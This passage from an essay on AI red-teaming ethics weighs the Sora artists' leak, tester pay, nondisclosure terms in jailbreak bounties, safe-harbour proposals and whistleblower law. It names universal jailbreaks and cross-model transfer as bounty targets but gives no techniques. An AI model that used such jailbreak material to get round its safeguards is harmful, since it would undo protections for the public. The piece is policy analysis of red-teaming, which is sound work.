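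The case for calling the artists research subjects is weaker. OpenAI did collect information about how they worked, but it seems to have done so to improve its product rather than to gain general knowledge about artists. The Common Rule would not have applied to a privately funded programme in any case. So the artists had no review board to complain to, and as volunteers they had little protection from employment law.

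### Did OpenAI exploit them?

The artists' accusation can be set out as an argument:

1. The artists gave OpenAI something valuable.
2. OpenAI gave them too little in return.
3. OpenAI could offer so little because it controlled access to a tool that they wanted.
4. Using such control to get a lopsided deal is taking unfair advantage.

OpenAI itself says that what it observed in early access improved the model's behaviour and its compliance with safety rules. Users made an average of roughly 1,700 requests each, though a few enthusiasts may have made most of them.

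It is less clear whether OpenAI gave too little, because free access was worth something. When Sora went on sale, the ChatGPT plan with the most generous video allowance cost $200 a month. Nine months at that price comes to $1,800, enough to pay for 36 hours of testing at $50 an hour, or about an hour a week. This was a good deal for an artist who made the films she wanted and occasionally reported a fault, but not for one who spent her evenings hunting for bugs.

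But the approval rule lowers that estimate. A film helps an artist's career only if people can see it, so access to a tool is worth less to her if its owner decides what she may show. Access also gives her no money for rent, though the same is true of most perks.

OpenAI's reply that nobody had to give feedback only partly answers the complaint, because the company also benefited from people's ordinary use of Sora. It observed their requests and turned some into evaluation prompts. Consent also doesn't rule out exploitation, since people can agree to an unfair deal. But the freedom to stop limits how unfair a deal can become. An artist who felt cheated could stop using Sora and lose only access, while a rater who depends on each day's wages can't leave so easily.

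Companies commonly ask volunteers to try unfinished software, and few people call this exploitation. Video game players who report crashes in an early release understand that they get to play sooner in return. A common practice isn't necessarily fair, but the artists do have some burden to explain how Sora was different. They could point to the competition and to the approval their work needed, since most game testers can post whatever they like about the game. They could also point out that OpenAI had promised a year earlier to pay members of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts, for their time on its projects. If OpenAI did invite the artists as red-teamers, it is hard to see why they should have worked unpaid.

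The claim about OpenAI's control is the weakest part of the argument. The stranded driver had only one tow truck available, but the artists named four open-source alternatives in their own letter. They added that not everyone has the hardware or skill to run these. Early access to Sora in 2024 also carried a prestige that the alternatives lacked, but missing out on that is much less serious than spending the night in a snowstorm.

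OpenAI probably treated some of the artists unfairly, especially any who did substantial testing at its request and could not freely show the results. It is much less plausible that it exploited all 300. Each case depends on what OpenAI asked the artist to do and what it refused to let her publish, and neither side has made those details public. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* quotes the musician André Allen Anjos, a tester who did not join the protest, as saying that most artists were "excited about being involved". He also said that a nondisclosure agreement limited what he could say, so his view is hard to weigh.

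### Was the leak justified?

The artists may have been wrong to open Sora to the public, even if OpenAI exploited them. They could have published the letter by itself.

Elwes defended the leak by asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits if artists' work was not off limits to OpenAI. This has some appeal as retaliation, but it leaves out the people the leak hurt. Every artist in the programme lost access, including those who were happy with the arrangement. External red-teaming had begun in September and was still under way, so the public also got a tool with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI's own filters presumably stayed on, and no serious harm from the 217 videos seems to have come to light.

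The protesters resembled people who commit civil disobedience. Many signed their names, and Elwes wrote that they knowingly gave up their access and any future part in OpenAI's programmes. But civil disobedience is easier to defend when people have tried milder methods first, and neither the letter nor Elwes's later account mentions an earlier complaint to the company.

The best argument for the leak is that a letter alone might have gone unread. Newspapers covered the complaint because the public could try an eagerly awaited video model for three hours. That makes the leak understandable, but an effective protest can still be unfair to bystanders, and the letter revealed no danger that people needed to see for themselves. The letter was justified, but the leak probably was not. A confidentiality agreement can make that distinction less clear, because the artists may have broken their terms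 merely by revealing that OpenAI approved their videos.

### What testers agree to keep secret

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal certain information. Several developers publish at least an outline of what they ask testers to sign. Many of their testing programmes are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Developers usually pay most for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of questions.

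| Programme | Pay | What testers must keep secret | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network (2023) | Payment for time on projects | Project work, possibly for ever | Their own separate research |
| Sora early access (2024) | Free access, with small awards for a few | Confidential details | Videos OpenAI had approved |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks (even after a fix), test questions, safeguards, models, other participants' names and nearly everything else | That the programme exists and that they take part |
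| OpenAI GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty (April 2026) | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | All prompts, replies, findings and communications | Nothing listed |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Rewards for valid reports | No nondisclosure agreement mentioned | Not stated |

In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The public programme it announced in March (OpenAI, 2026) excludes jailbreaks, so the most open terms apply to work where secrecy about dangerous biology matters least.

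A large prize can underpay testers and also tempt them to work longer than they otherwise would. Suppose a tester spends 80 hours on the biology challenge and has a 2 per cent chance of winning the $50,000 prize (the hours and odds are invented). Her expected pay is $1,000, or $12.50 an hour, which is poor for skilled work. Yet the prize may keep her working long after she would have quit an hourly job. A developer could largely avoid both problems by paying accepted testers a modest hourly rate and offering a smaller prize on top.

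Some of this secrecy protects the public. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model could help someone cause harm, and researchers withhold some biological findings for the same reason. A developer can justify keeping the method secret until the flaw is fixed, and perhaps afterwards if it also works on other companies' models. Hiding testers' names from outsiders may protect them from people who want to buy their techniques.

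Other secrecy protects the developer's reputation. News that a company paid late, ignored a report or gave red-teamers no warning about graphic content would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) nevertheless forbids participants to disclose any information related to the programme beyond the two permitted facts. The secrecy terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cover all communications. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have meant to silence complaints, but testers cannot tell that from the terms.

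Four things a tester may need to do show where confidentiality should stop.

A tester who reads disturbing material may need counselling. Secrecy is not a good reason to forbid this, because therapists have their own duty of confidentiality and can help a client who has read descriptions of torture without knowing which prompt produced them. None of the published outlines of confidentiality agreements mentions an exception for therapists, although the full agreements may contain one. Adding a sentence about the exception to the outline would spare a distressed tester from consulting a lawyer before she calls a counsellor.

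She may also need to report mistreatment. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks earn a reward by its "sole criteria and discretion", and a participant who thinks it wrongly refused to pay her can't publish the jailbreak as evidence. The secrecy rule is meant for safety, but it also shields the company from criticism, even if nobody intended that. An independent referee, bound by the same secrecy, could settle such disputes without exposing the flaw. American labour law generally protects employees who discuss their pay and conditions with each other, but it excludes independent contractors, as most bounty hunters are.

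Warning about a danger is harder, because the information that proves the danger may itself need to stay secret. Suppose a tester reports a universal jailbreak, the developer does not fix it for months, and she finds that it also works on a competitor's model. Posting it on social media would help attackers. She could avoid that by reporting it confidentially to the competitor or to a government body such as AISI, but Anthropic's terms forbid disclosure of any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent. A contract meant to protect the public would name the bodies she may tell.

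Publication can usually wait, as it does in ordinary software security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. A jailbreak may be harder to fix than a software bug, so a fixed deadline could be too short. But if testers can never discuss even resolved flaws, the developer decides what everyone else learns. OpenAI (2023) notes that it has published many red-teaming findings itself, which is useful, but the company chooses what to publish. Testers could instead have the right to publish a general account after a fix, without working prompts, and an outside specialist could judge disagreements.

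Developers also keep more control over their own information than they allow participants over theirs. Anthropic's terms let the company use, store, share or publish everything a participant submits, indefinitely and without owing her anything more. The terms also let the company control what she may say about its model.

### Protection for outside testers

People who test a model without an invitation have signed no nondisclosure agreement, but the developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of service and, in the worst case, sue them or accuse them of a computer crime. A researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions to test whether it refuses can look to the developer much like someone who wants to build a bomb.

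In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers voluntarily make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing such work. An independent party, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies for this protection. Longpre's team argued that the legal promise is of little use alone, because researchers who lose their accounts can't continue their work.

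Because the proposal protects conduct and not job titles, it deals fairly well with developers' possible objection that attackers would claim to be researchers. It would cover someone who reports a flaw privately and leaves other users' data alone, but not someone who sells the technique. It would not have covered the Sora artists, because they gave the public access to the model instead of reporting a fault in it.

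Researchers have only partial official protection. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers a researcher who tests a model for racism or dangerous advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on harmful generative AI output from a copyright rule against bypassing technical locks.

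HackerOne, which hosts many bug bounties, records whether a programme offers HackerOne's standard safe harbour and whether it offers one specifically for AI. For a vulnerability programme that Anthropic (2026) has closed, the record lists the standard protection but leaves the AI entry blank. A tester could not rely on a blank entry in court, though it does not show that Anthropic refused the AI protection.

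### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report danger or lawbreaking, but many were written for employees. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't protect outside red-teamers, who may know as much about a model's dangers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who did the same work as those employees.

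The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016, gives any individual, including contractors and volunteers, immunity under trade secret law for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not cover reports of dangerous model behavior that involve no suspected violation, and the Act does not stop a developer from dropping a tester from its next project. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect contractors from retaliation, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

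British whistleblowing law protects "workers", a category that includes some contractors but generally excludes volunteers. It voids any contract term, including one in a nondisclosure agreement, that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has the widest coverage, protecting self-employed people and volunteers as well as employees. It forbids retaliation, and contracts cannot waive these rights. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. A volunteer normally has to report internally or to an authority before going public, unless the public is in imminent danger or there is good reason to expect retaliation or inaction. A European artist who learned through early access that a developer was breaking the AI Act could report it despite her confidentiality agreement. The directive would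 probably not have helped the Sora protesters, because unpaid testing and control over what artists publish are not in themselves breaches of the AI Act.
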